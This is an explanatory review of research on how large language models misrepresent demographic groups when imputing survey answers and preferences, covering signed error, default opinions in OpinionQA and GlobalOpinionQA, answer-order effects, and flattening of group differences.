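# Detecting demographic groups that language models misrepresent when they fill in people's preferences

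## What it means to misrepresent a group's preferences

Preference imputation means filling in a person's missing answer, ranking or utility (a number for how much the person values an option) with a model's prediction. Statisticians have imputed skipped survey answers for decades. Researchers and polling companies now do it with large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. The results can be used in a poll, a policy consultation or a collective decision.

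A model can fill in preferences accurately on average and still get one group wrong in a consistent direction, so that older people, say, or the members of a religion appear to want something they do not want. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in which imputed answers were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Such errors matter most where nobody asks the group itself, because decision-makers then see only the imputed answers.

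### How the imputation works

When members of a survey panel have answered only some of the questions, an analyst can use a language model to fill in the rest. For each missing answer, the analyst writes a prompt containing what is known about that person. The simplest prompts give only a demographic profile, such as age, gender, race, education and party. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) used a profile of up to 15 demographic fields along with eight of the respondent's answers to other questions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of interviews in which an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The transcripts were about 6,500 words long on average. A model given this much information about one person is often called a "digital twin".

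The model then returns a prediction, which in its simplest form is a single answer. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) asked for one vote per person, Democrat or Republican. Wang and colleagues instead took a probability for every answer option. An analyst can also ask for a ranking or a utility. Welfare calculations need utilities because they add up how much people gain or lose.

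Finally, the analyst pools the results for each group, either by counting single answers or by averaging probabilities. Suppose the model gives every member of a group a 60% chance of voting Democratic. Averaging the probabilities gives a Democratic share of 60%, while counting each person's likelier vote gives 100%. Qi and colleagues point out that under the second method, a change in someone's probability has no effect unless it crosses one half, at which point it switches that person's whole vote.

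People use language models to fill in preferences because asking people directly is slow, expensive and increasingly unsuccessful. According to the survey firm Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, also hope to model hard-to-reach populations, though the polling company Gallup will not use simulated responses for its published population estimates. Other companies already sell simulated responses. The polling company YouGov, for example, offers Parallax, in which AI twins, each matched to a different real panel member, answer a client's questions within seconds. The client can then check the results against a survey of real people.

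### Defaults, groups and individuals

When a prompt asks a survey question without saying whom to represent, the model replies with its default opinion. Prompting the model to answer as a member of a given group, or as a given person, is called steering. A prompt that describes a 70-year-old Baptist woman is asking about a group, and the right reply is a spread of answers, since Baptist women of 70 disagree with one another. If the prompt is about one particular panelist, there is a single right answer, which that panelist can supply.

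A model asked about an individual may give an answer closer to its own default than to that person's view. Park and colleagues, who first published their study in 2024 and have since rerun it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, checked this for 200 participants. Simulations given only a person's demographics agreed with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time, and with the actual person 61% of the time. When the simulations were also given the person's interview and survey answers, they agreed with the uninformed simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

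A model's default opinion may be far from the views of rural Catholics, for example. This is an imputation error only if the model gives that opinion when asked to answer for them.

### Signed error and absolute error

To measure error, we need reference answers, which are answers that people gave themselves. A group's signed error is the imputed value minus the reference value, averaged over the group. For a yes-or-no question, this is the imputed share of "yes" minus the real share. If 60% of a group favour a proposal, the signed error is +10 points when the model imputes 70% and −10 points when it imputes 50%. The group's absolute error is the signed error without its sign, which is 10 points in both cases.

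A model misrepresents a group when the group's signed error differs from zero by more than sampling noise can explain. Qi and colleagues test for this by computing a 95% confidence interval for each group's signed error and checking whether it excludes zero.

An invented example shows why the sign matters. Two groups have 100 members each, 60 of whom favour a proposal, and the model correctly predicts the preferences of 80 members in each group.

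| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Really in favour | 60 | 60 |
| Correct predictions | 80 | 80 |
| Supporters imputed as opponents | 10 | 0 |
| Opponents imputed as supporters | 10 | 20 |
| Imputed as in favour | 60 | 80 |
| Signed error | 0 | +20 points |

In Group A the 20 mistakes cancel out, so the group's predicted share is exact. In Group B they are all in the same direction, so a solid majority becomes an overwhelming one. Accuracy is 80% in both groups, and any other measure based only on the size of individual mistakes is also the same for both. Root-mean-square error is one such measure, because it squares each mistake before averaging and so loses its direction. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), a study that imputed missing answers about disaster preparedness, reports both signed bias and root-mean-square error for each method.

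The signed error is the number of false "yes" predictions minus the number of false "no" predictions, divided by the size of the group. The error rate is the sum of those two numbers divided by the size of the group. A group's absolute error can therefore be anywhere from zero to its error rate. Real errors can come close to that maximum. Across three US presidential elections, Qi and colleagues found group errors of 10 points or more while individual accuracy stayed near 85%. In a group whose own accuracy is 85%, a 10-point error means that five of every six wrong predictions were in the same direction.

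Pursuing accuracy can itself cause a model to misrepresent a group. Suppose 70 of a group's 100 members favour something and the model has no other information about them. Its best guess for each person is "in favour", which is right 70 times but produces an imputed share of 100%. Drawing answers at random in a 70–30 ratio would be right only about 58 times but would get the share roughly right. The example is plausible, since in the study by Park and colleagues, simulation from demographics alone was 60.4% accurate, while giving everyone the sample's most common answer was 59.3% accurate. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, warn that judging imputations by accuracy favours methods that are too deterministic. They ranked 84 ways of prompting a model, first by accuracy and then by how well the completed data reproduced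 a known statistical relationship. For the stronger of their two models, the correlation between the rankings was at most 0.32.

Group A's errors cancel out, as one hopes random errors will, while Group B's are systematic. If each of 20 mistakes is equally likely to go either way, the typical imbalance is about the square root of 20, or 4.5 people, which is 4.5 percentage points in a group of 100. In a group of 10,000 with 2,000 mistakes, it is about 45 people, or less than half a point. Random error therefore shrinks relative to the size of the group as the group grows, but Group B's error would stay at 20 points.

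Models add some randomness of their own, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. An analyst can remove much of this variation by asking several times and taking the majority answer. This does not correct a mistake that the model makes on every run, and Qi and colleagues found that repeated queries did not reduce misrepresentation.

### What misrepresentation is not

Misrepresenting a group is most easily confused with predicting its members' preferences less accurately. Suppose a model predicts a yes-or-no preference for two groups of 100 people. In the first group, it gets only 60 people right, but the 40 mistakes are split evenly between yes and no, so the predicted share of each answer is exact. In the second, it gets 90 people right, but all ten mistakes go the same way, so the share is off by 10 points. The first group has more reason to complain if the predictions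 decide something for each person separately, while the second has more reason if the predictions are added up in a vote or a poll.

A sample is unrepresentative when the wrong mix of people takes part. Park and colleagues aimed for a sample that was 27.0% Democratic and recruited one that was 35.3% Democratic; people without a high school degree made up 2.3% of the sample against a target of 10.6%. Even a flawless simulation of every participant would have reproduced that imbalance. As Holtdirk and colleagues explain, survey researchers usually handle missing people by weighting the ones they have, and use imputation for questions that participants skipped. Comparing imputed answers with the same people's own answers separates the model's errors from the sample's imbalance, because the imbalance affects both sets of answers equally. This works only if those people answered in earnest. Pew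 Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) describes survey-takers who make no effort to answer truthfully and just want the reward, which makes the reference answers unreliable.

Misrepresenting a group's preferences is different from being hostile to the group. A model that describes a religious group in glowing terms still misrepresents its members if it credits them with more enthusiasm for foreign aid than they express, while a model that insults them may still impute their answers correctly. Equal treatment doesn't guarantee faithful representation either. Methods for fair hiring often aim at similar treatment across groups, but Qi and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal when the groups really differ. If 90% of one group and 40% of another support a candidate, a correction that moves both estimates to 65% treats the groups alike but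 misstates each group's support by 25 points. Such errors can do harm even without ill will. Wang and colleagues note that research on algorithmic harms classifies a false account of what a group thinks as a representational harm.

Finally, a group can lose without being misrepresented. Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes on a new road. Of its 100 farmers, 90 are opposed; among the other 900 residents, 600 are in favour. The road wins by 610 to 390. If a model's imputed answers match those figures, the farmers lose, but their views are fully counted. If the model had imputed only 50 farmers as opposed, the road would have won by 650 to 350. The outcome is the same, but the model has understated the farmers' opposition by 40 percentage points. Smaller groups do seem to be at greater risk of such errors. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that model performance deteriorates substantially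 for less common groups such as Black Republicans, which is a problem for using imputation on people whom surveys struggle to reach.

### What counts as the truth

All of these definitions make the choice to treat people's stated answers as the truth. A person's answer may differ from their interests, their behavior, or what they would think after a week of reading. But an auditor who corrected for these differences would replace the group's view of itself with the auditor's own, which is the fault the audit is meant to find.

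People don't always give the same answer twice. When Park and colleagues asked the same people the same questions two weeks later, 79.5% of the answers matched. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 between two rounds of answers about four weeks apart, from 2,058 people on 49 questions, after subtracting each question's average. Some people were unsure to begin with, some misread or misclicked, and some changed their minds.

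Researchers therefore use retest consistency, the rate at which people repeat their own earlier answers, as a practical ceiling on accuracy. The best prompted simulation by Park and colleagues, which combined interviews and surveys, matched 72.8% of answers, or about 92% of that ceiling. Simulation from demographics reached about 76% of the ceiling. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the often-cited figure of 85% from the study's original version is also a ratio to retest consistency, so the raw agreement was lower.

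A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, so retest consistency is not a strict ceiling on accuracy. Someone who says "yes" nine times in ten will agree with themselves on 82% of retests, but a model that always predicts "yes" for that person will be right 90% of the time. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) points out that retests also count real changes of opinion as inconsistency, and so understate how reliable people's answers are. In the data of Park and colleagues, retest consistency differed by 5.2 points between the most and least consistent ideological groups, so part of any gap in accuracy between such groups may come from how consistently people answer rather than from the model.

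Wavering is a much weaker explanation for a signed error. Over a couple of weeks, respondents who switch from "yes" to "no" roughly offset those who switch the other way, so the group's share of "yes" answers changes far less than individual answers do. Wavering could explain many of the 20 wrong predictions in Group A, but not why all 20 in Group B went the same way.

If nobody has asked a person a question, an imputed answer is correct only if it matches what the person would have said, which nobody can look up. Utilities are even harder to check, because people seldom state them and an analyst has to infer them from choices or ratings. Researchers usually hide answers that people have already given instead, impute them, and compare the two, as Wang and colleagues did. How well a good result carries over to a new question depends on how closely that question resembles the hidden ones. Marlar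 and Ritter write that Gallup plans to test how much accuracy declines as questions move away from the topics of the original interviews.

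## Whose opinions models express by default

A language model's default opinions are closer to some people's views than to others'. Since 2023, researchers have measured these defaults by asking models questions from published polls, without saying whom to represent, and comparing the answers with those of the people polled. The defaults matter when a model fills in people's preferences because telling it whom to represent may not fully overcome them, as Park and colleagues found when they gave a model only a person's demographics.

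### The OpinionQA study

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset built from 15 Pew Research Center polls that ran between 2017 and 2021. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy, science and family life, and shows how each of 60 US demographic groups answered them. The researchers put the questions to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, trained only to predict internet text. The other five were trained further on human demonstrations or ratings to make them more helpful.

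A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. After a question with options labelled A to D, the researchers read off the probability of each letter, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. They then compared this distribution with the shares of a group's members who chose each option, using a measure they call alignment:

alignment = the average over all questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

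N is the number of options. W is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps they move along the scale.

If a group splits 40/30/20/10 over four ordered options and a model puts all its probability on the first, turning the group's distribution into the model's means moving 30% of the answers one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps. The distance W is therefore 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0. The largest possible distance with four options is 3, so alignment is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the model put everything on the last option instead, W would be 2.0 and alignment about 0.33. The researchers chose this measure because it accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that answers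 "not at all".

The measure favors models that spread probability across the options. A model that gave each of the four options 25% would score 0.83 against the same group, well above a model that always gave the group's most common answer. Alignment also doesn't show whether a model's average answer is too high or too low. If half a group chooses option 1 and half chooses option 4, a model split evenly between options 2 and 3 scores 0.67, although its average answer is right. W is never smaller than the gap between the two average answers, so high alignment limits the size of the signed error, but low alignment doesn't show that there is any signed error.

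All 60 groups matched the opinions of the US public more closely than any of the nine models did. Most of the models matched the public about as closely as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The table gives the alignment of two OpenAI models with selected groups. Davinci is a base model, and text-davinci-003 is a feedback-tuned model of the same size.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
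|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Protestant | 0.787 | 0.694 |
| Mormon | 0.769 | 0.696 |
| Agnostic | 0.767 | 0.716 |
| Widowed | 0.777 | 0.694 |
| Never married | 0.795 | 0.699 |
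| Attends services more than weekly | 0.784 | 0.689 |
| Never attends services | 0.782 | 0.700 |

The base model, davinci, was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals, the well-off and the non-religious. Education followed the same pattern as income. Davinci was closer to people who had not finished high school (0.801) than to postgraduates (0.775), while text-davinci-003 was closer to postgraduates (0.716) than to people who had not finished high school (0.684). Differences by race were small in both models.

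On a four-option question, the difference of 0.060 between liberals and the very conservative is about a fifth of a step along the scale. This is an average over 1,498 questions, many of them unrelated to politics, so the gap on a divisive question can be much larger.

Santurkar and colleagues report that all the models poorly represented people over 65, the widowed, Mormons and frequent worshippers. The table only partly supports this. Davinci matched the most frequent worshippers about as well as people who never attend services, and text-davinci-003 matched Mormons slightly better than Protestants. The age gap was clear in the base model (0.025) but almost vanished in text-davinci-003 (0.002).

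That last result also complicates the usual explanation for the skew. The groups that best matched OpenAI's feedback-tuned models resemble the workers whose ratings OpenAI had used for an earlier model. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. If the models had simply absorbed the raters' opinions, feedback tuning should have widened the age gap.

The group whose opinions a model matched best also varied by topic. On religion, text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives. For each demographic trait, such as income or ideology, the researchers measured how often the group that matched a model best overall also matched it best on a particular topic. For text-davinci-003, it did so 57.5% of the time.

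### Collapse onto the commonest view

Every group in the table scored lower with text-davinci-003 than with davinci, partly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas the members of any real group disagree. To check whether the model was choosing the most common answers of particular groups, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each political group's real distribution until nearly all of it was on the group's most common (modal) answer. They then compared the result with the model's answers on contentious topics. The model's answers were close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. For instance, its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%.

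A model can therefore match a group's most common answers and still represent the group badly. Text-davinci-003 looks like a good stand-in for Democrats by that measure, but it leaves out every Democrat who disagrees with the majority of the party. This is one form of flattening, the loss of real differences between or within groups.

The researchers also tried steering, using 22 groups and 500 especially contentious questions. They described the group to the model in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question, they kept the description that best matched the group's real answers. An analyst without those answers can't do this, so the results are somewhat optimistic. Most models moved closer to the groups, but usually by a similar amount for all of them, so the disparities remained.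 After steering, text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 for liberals and 0.748 for conservatives. text-davinci-002 had the smallest remaining gaps, scoring 0.817 for Democrats and 0.812 for Republicans, but 0.795 for Muslims and 0.818 for Protestants.

### Defaults across countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to other countries with a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. Its 2,556 questions come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys (2,203) and the World Values Survey (353). The researchers work at Anthropic and tested one of the company's models, which had been trained using human feedback and a written set of principles.

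Their similarity measure is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over questions. This distance compares each of two distributions with their average, and ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no answer in common. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it ignores the order of the options, so mistaking "agree" for "agree strongly" lowers the similarity as much as mistaking it for "disagree strongly".

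By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its answers did not resemble those of people in any country. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of people in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia chose it.

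The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. For countries such as China and Russia, this made its answers most similar to those of the country named. But average similarity can hide large errors on individual questions. About 31% of Russians, and about the same share of Americans, told pollsters that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked to answer as a Russian. Steering thus replaced an underestimate of about 30 points with an overestimate of about 43. The model's explanation cited conservative family values and Orthodox Christianity.

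Translating the questions helped much less. Answers to questions asked in Russian still resembled those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans more than those of Russians. Specifying a nationality and asking in that country's language could even produce different answers. When asked how a Turk would respond, the model answered that the government should be able to prevent calls for violent protest, the view of 57% of people in Turkey. When asked the same question in Turkish, it answered that people should have the right to make such calls.

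The World Values Survey has since become the standard test for national values. Its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each (*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, 2025). *Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarises earlier tests. In one of them, the default answers of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reflected Western European values. Naming a culture in the prompt improved the match in over 70% of countries but did not remove the bias.

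*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on ten indicators of values in 40 countries. The models were good at placing countries relative to one another but poor at tracking how their values had changed. A society whose opinions have recently changed may therefore be at greater risk of being misrepresented than a test against one past survey suggests.

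### What has changed in newer models

The political skew persists in GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested it on a nearly identical set of OpinionQA questions with the same measure. The model scored 0.717 for liberals and 0.660 for conservatives. Its gap between Democrats and Republicans was 0.047, compared with 0.039 for text-davinci-003 and 0.012 for davinci.

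The broadest recent test, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers asked each model 47 questions about values and opinions in English, 20 times each, took its most frequent answer to each question, and measured how far each respondent's answer was from it. Averaged over a group, this distance is the Wasserstein distance between the group's answers and those of a model that always gives its most frequent answer. The scores therefore mean much the same as in OpinionQA, although they are scaled slightly differently.

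The largest gap was between countries. Swedes scored 0.090 higher than Bulgarians on average across the ten models. People in Scandinavia and central Europe generally scored near the top, and people in some Balkan and Baltic countries scored near the bottom. The spread between countries barely changed when the researchers reweighted each country's respondents to have the same mix of education, income, religion and other traits, so differences in these traits explain little of it.

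Among social groups, scores differed most by religion. Muslims scored 0.035 below the overall average, the lowest of any group, and about 0.05 below Protestants. More religious people generally scored lower. People who felt most comfortable on their household's income scored 0.039 above those who felt least comfortable, and scores also rose with education. People who did not consider themselves part of their country's ethnic majority scored 0.01 below average.

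Wightman and colleagues suggest that the choice of questions may explain some of these differences. Several questions concern gender equality and same-sex couples, and most models respond to these by either supporting equal rights or refusing to answer. A survey with more questions about taxes or policing could rank the groups differently. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer 21% of the time and DeepSeek V4 about 1%. Because of refusals, the researchers left out eight questions that not every model had answered, most of them about controversial topics or specific institutions, where imputation errors might matter most.

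Together with the 2023 results, these findings suggest that feedback-tuned models still tend to be closer to liberal, educated, well-off and less religious people, and to people in richer Western countries. The early base models skewed the other way on income and education. Age no longer has a consistent effect. On average, the ten models matched the youngest and oldest Europeans worst, but this average combined models that were further from the young with others that were further from the old. The comparison with 2023 is loose because the studies used different populations and questions.

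It is unclear why models from competing companies lean the same way. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) put OpinionQA questions to reward models, which score candidate replies during feedback training. Ranking demographic groups by how closely each reward model matched their opinions gave a similar order for every model. If many developers train against scores with the same skew, their models could well develop similar defaults. However, Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of feedback training and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions their model's answers resembled.

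### From skewed defaults to skewed imputation

It is tempting to conclude that models will misrepresent the groups furthest from their defaults. The argument needs three premises:

1. The model's default answer is further from some groups' average answers than from others'.
2. Steering closes part of that distance but not all of it, and closes about the same fraction for every group.
3. Both of these hold for the questions that an analyst wants to impute, and not only for the ones that researchers have tested.

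If steering closes the same fraction of the distance between the model's default and each group's true opinion, the remaining error points towards the default and is larger for groups further from it. Let d be the share of "yes" in the default, t the true share in the group, and s the fraction of the distance that steering closes. The imputed share is d + s(t − d), so the signed error is (1 − s)(d − t). Suppose the default is 80% in favour and steering closes three quarters of the distance. A group that is 70% in favour gets an imputed share of 72.5%, an error of 2.5 points. A group that is 40% in favour gets 50%, an error of 10 points.

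There is good evidence that describing a demographic group in a prompt moves a model only part of the way towards that group's views, but how far it moves varies widely. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing the whole demographic identity in a prompt moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards the new group's real views. In *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in three small open models on the World Values Survey. Describing the respondents in the prompt cut the Wasserstein distance from the real answers by 19%, 21% and 30%. Training extra components for each demographic attribute cut it by nearly half in two of these models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

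The question about sex outside marriage is at the other extreme. Asking the model to answer as a Russian moved its answer about 2.4 times as far as needed. When s is greater than 1, the error points away from the default, so the model exaggerates how different the group is. You therefore can't tell whether the steered answers will be too liberal or too conservative just from knowing that the default is too liberal for a group.

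Steering also works better for some traits than for others. *Readable, Faithful, Used* found that race was the weakest attribute everywhere it measured. This could explain an apparent mismatch between studies. In OpinionQA, the default answers of both davinci and text-davinci-003 were at least as close to Black respondents as to White ones, yet the Pew test by Chapekis and colleagues found that imputed answers were especially error-prone for Black adults. Ranking groups by default alignment would not have predicted those errors. The two kinds of evidence do agree for Republicans.

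Even if a steered model matches a group's answers to each question, it may get the correlations between those answers wrong. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, simulated ten demographic groups' answers to 193 World Values Survey questions, either by describing the group in the prompt or by using an existing model trained on Reddit posts from such groups. The trained model came closer to the real distribution of answers on individual questions, while prompting was slightly better at reproducing which answers go together. Neither method came close to the correlations in the human answers. An analyst who imputes support for two policies separately could therefore get both totals right and still misjudge how many people would accept both together.

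The assumption that results carry over to new questions is the hardest to check. If a model is closest to liberals overall but to conservatives on religion, an analyst can't apply a single default lean to a new topic. The default lean should also matter less when the prompt includes a person's interview and earlier answers.

### Option order and evenly spread answers

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) also dispute the premise that models' default opinions are really closer to some groups than to others. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, they argue that multiple-choice answers reflect a question's format more than a model's opinions. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey, with the answer options in many different orders.

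A model that responded only to the content of the options would choose each label equally often across all orderings, so with two options it would choose "A" half the time. Every model deviated substantially from this, and the smaller ones deviated most. For GPT-2, reversing the options "male" and "female" could change which sex the model appeared to over-represent. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) also measured large effects of option order in two Llama 2 models, and the effect was greater in the larger model.

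Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over the different orders. The base models' answers became almost uniform, with each option about equally likely whatever the question. Models trained to follow instructions varied more, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to uniform than to the census figures on 19 of the 25 questions.

A model that picks every answer equally often will seem to favour groups whose answers are more evenly spread. On a question with four options, its alignment is 0.83 with a group whose answers split 40/30/20/10, but 0.63 with a group whose answers split 70/20/10/0. The first group appears much better represented, although the model has expressed no opinion. When the researchers repeated their analysis on the OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA questions, alignment again followed how evenly each group's answers were spread. People on low incomes,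 moderates, Protestants and Catholics had the most even answers in their categories, and the base models had matched these groups best. People over 65 and the widowed had the least even answers.

Santurkar and colleagues had tested for order effects by shuffling the options, and reported that the ranking of groups stayed largely the same. This doesn't answer the objection, because a model that answers uniformly produces the same ranking whatever order the options are in.

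The objection looks sound for base models, and it weakens the claim that they are biased against the old and the widowed. It is less convincing as an explanation of the political and economic skew of feedback-tuned models. If uniform answers favour the groups that base models match best, they favour people on low incomes, and conservatives at least as much as liberals. AI21's base model j1-grande scored 0.800 for conservatives and 0.786 for liberals. Text-davinci-003 has the opposite skew, so uniform answers can't have produced it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that order effects might explain the skew, but then it should have changed when Santurkar's team shuffled the options.

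The newer studies only partly avoid the effects of answer order. Graham and colleagues measured the probabilities of option letters, as OpinionQA did, so order could have affected their scores. Wightman and colleagues instead asked for a number on a labelled scale, but always presented the scale in the survey's original direction. They also calculated how a model that always chose the middle of the scale would score, and concluded that a group's tendency to give extreme or moderate answers doesn't explain their main findings. It may explain some of the results for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which tend to answer near the midpoint. These two models had the highest overall alignment of the ten, at 0.745 and 0.708, and caution as well as shared values may have contributed to their scores.

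### Why published studies disagree

Studies disagree about how well language models represent demographic groups. In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 211 papers that touched on this question and were available before December 2024. They classed 29% as concluding that models are representative, 34% as concluding that models are representative of some groups but not others, and 32% as concluding that models are not representative. The remaining 5% drew no conclusion.

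These figures combine results from papers on different questions. Only 23% of the papers simulated people, while 43% studied models that give advice, where being representative means serving different groups equally well. The reviewers also counted a paper as positive if it proposed a method for reducing bias and found that the method worked, which implies that the original model had a problem.

Studies of the same population can disagree because they measure different things. Argyle and colleagues steered GPT-3 with descriptions of Americans and judged it favourably based on correlations between simulated and real answers, while OpinionQA measured the distance between distributions of answers. A model can correctly rank people by how likely they are to vote Republican, and so do well on correlation, while understating Republican support in every group. That understatement is the error that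 matters for a vote or a welfare calculation.

Papers that looked less closely at individual groups were also more likely to reach a positive conclusion. Among papers with a positive conclusion, 30% reported no results broken down by group, compared with 10% of those with a negative one. Conclusions were positive in 45% of papers that did not define the population they were studying, 22% of those that explicitly studied the United States, and 11% of those that studied the whole world. These differences don't prove that closer inspection leads to worse results, since researchers who expect a problem may be more likely to look for one. But many of the positive papers don't report enough detail to show whether models misrepresent particular groups. Of those that concluded models represent racial groups well, 47% did not report which racial groups they had examined.

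## When models flatten, exaggerate or reverse group differences

People often use surveys to compare groups, for instance to learn whether older people want a policy more than younger people do, and by how much. An analyst can measure how badly a model distorts such a comparison by dividing the imputed difference between two groups by the real one. A ratio between 0 and 1 means the model has flattened the difference, a ratio above 1 means it has exaggerated it, and a ratio below 0 means it has reversed it. The invented figures below show the real support for a proposal and three ways of getting it wrong.

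| | Older people in favour | Younger people in favour | Difference | Ratio to real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 70% | 50% | +20 points | |
| Flattened | 64% | 56% | +8 points | 0.4 |
| Exaggerated | 80% | 50% | +30 points | 1.5 |
| Reversed | 55% | 60% | −5 points | −0.25 |

The imputed difference equals the real difference plus the first group's signed error minus the second group's. So if the difference is distorted, the model has the share wrong for at least one of the groups. But the model can also get both shares wrong without distorting the difference. If it adds 10 points to both groups, their shares come out at 80% and 60% instead of 70% and 50%, and the ratio of the imputed difference to the real one is still 1.

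If steering moves a model the same fraction of the way from its default towards every group, the ratio equals that fraction, because the default cancels out when we subtract one group's imputed share from the other's.

Flattening can leave the overall result unchanged. In the second row of the table, the errors are −6 and +6 points, so total support is exactly right if the two groups are equally large. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found something similar when they had ChatGPT answer as people described in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Overall, its opinions closely resembled the human ones, but the match was worse for the relationships between demographic traits and "feeling thermometer" scores, which record how warmly people feel towards various groups. The results also changed with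 the wording of the prompt and the month in which it was run.

### Flattening within a group

Angelina Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) use "flattening" differently, to mean portraying the members of one group as more alike than they are. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did this in the OpinionQA study when it put nearly all its probability on a single answer.

A model can flatten the differences within groups while exaggerating those between them. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B favour a proposal, and a model gives every person their group's most common answer. Imputed support is then 100% in A and 0% in B, so the disagreement within each group disappears and the difference between the groups grows from 20 points to 100. A model that instead imputes 50% support in both groups keeps disagreement within each group but erases the difference between them.

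### Flattened attitudes in two US surveys

*Necessary for What?*, the study of demographic profiles by Wang and colleagues, is mainly about differences between groups. It used two surveys of people in the United States: a 2019 wave of Pew's American Trends Panel about economic inequality (1,000 respondents, 63 questions to impute) and the 2023 International Social Survey Programme module on national identity and citizenship (1,513 respondents, 27 questions). Eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, imputed answers in both surveys. Three models that run only on their developers' servers (GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5) imputed answers only in the Pew survey.

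Every prompt contained eight of the respondent's answers to other questions. Some prompts had no demographic profile, some had the respondent's own 15-field profile, and some had the profile of another respondent chosen at random.

For comparison, they fitted a regression, a standard statistical model, to other respondents' answers to each question, and gave it the same information about the person that the language model had. If the regression finds a difference between two groups and the language model doesn't, the language model failed to use information it had. The regression can only learn from people who have already answered the question, so it can't replace the language model.

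Ratios are unreliable when the real difference is tiny, since imputing a 3-point difference when the real one is 1 point gives a ratio of 3. Wang and colleagues therefore counted a difference between two groups as real only if it was at least 5 points and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. This left 1,281 differences in the Pew panel and 1,268 in the national identity survey. A model reproduced a difference if its imputed difference passed the same test in the same direction, reversed it if it passed in the opposite direction, and missed it otherwise. This count ignores differences that a model imputes between groups that actually agree, so it is better at detecting flattening than exaggeration.

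In the Pew panel, the median open-weight model reproduced 22.6% of the real differences without a profile and 41.8% with the respondent's own profile. With the profile, the models missed 55% of the differences, while the regression missed 19%. The imputed differences were mostly far too small. The median ratio of imputed to real differences was 0.21 in both surveys, compared with 0.74 and 0.55 for the regression. For three in ten of the real differences, a researcher using the models' answers would have concluded that the two groups differed by less than 5 points.

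In one such case, Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White respondents to think that reducing economic inequality should not be a priority for Washington. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, although the prompts stated each person's race. The regression imputed a difference of 17 points.

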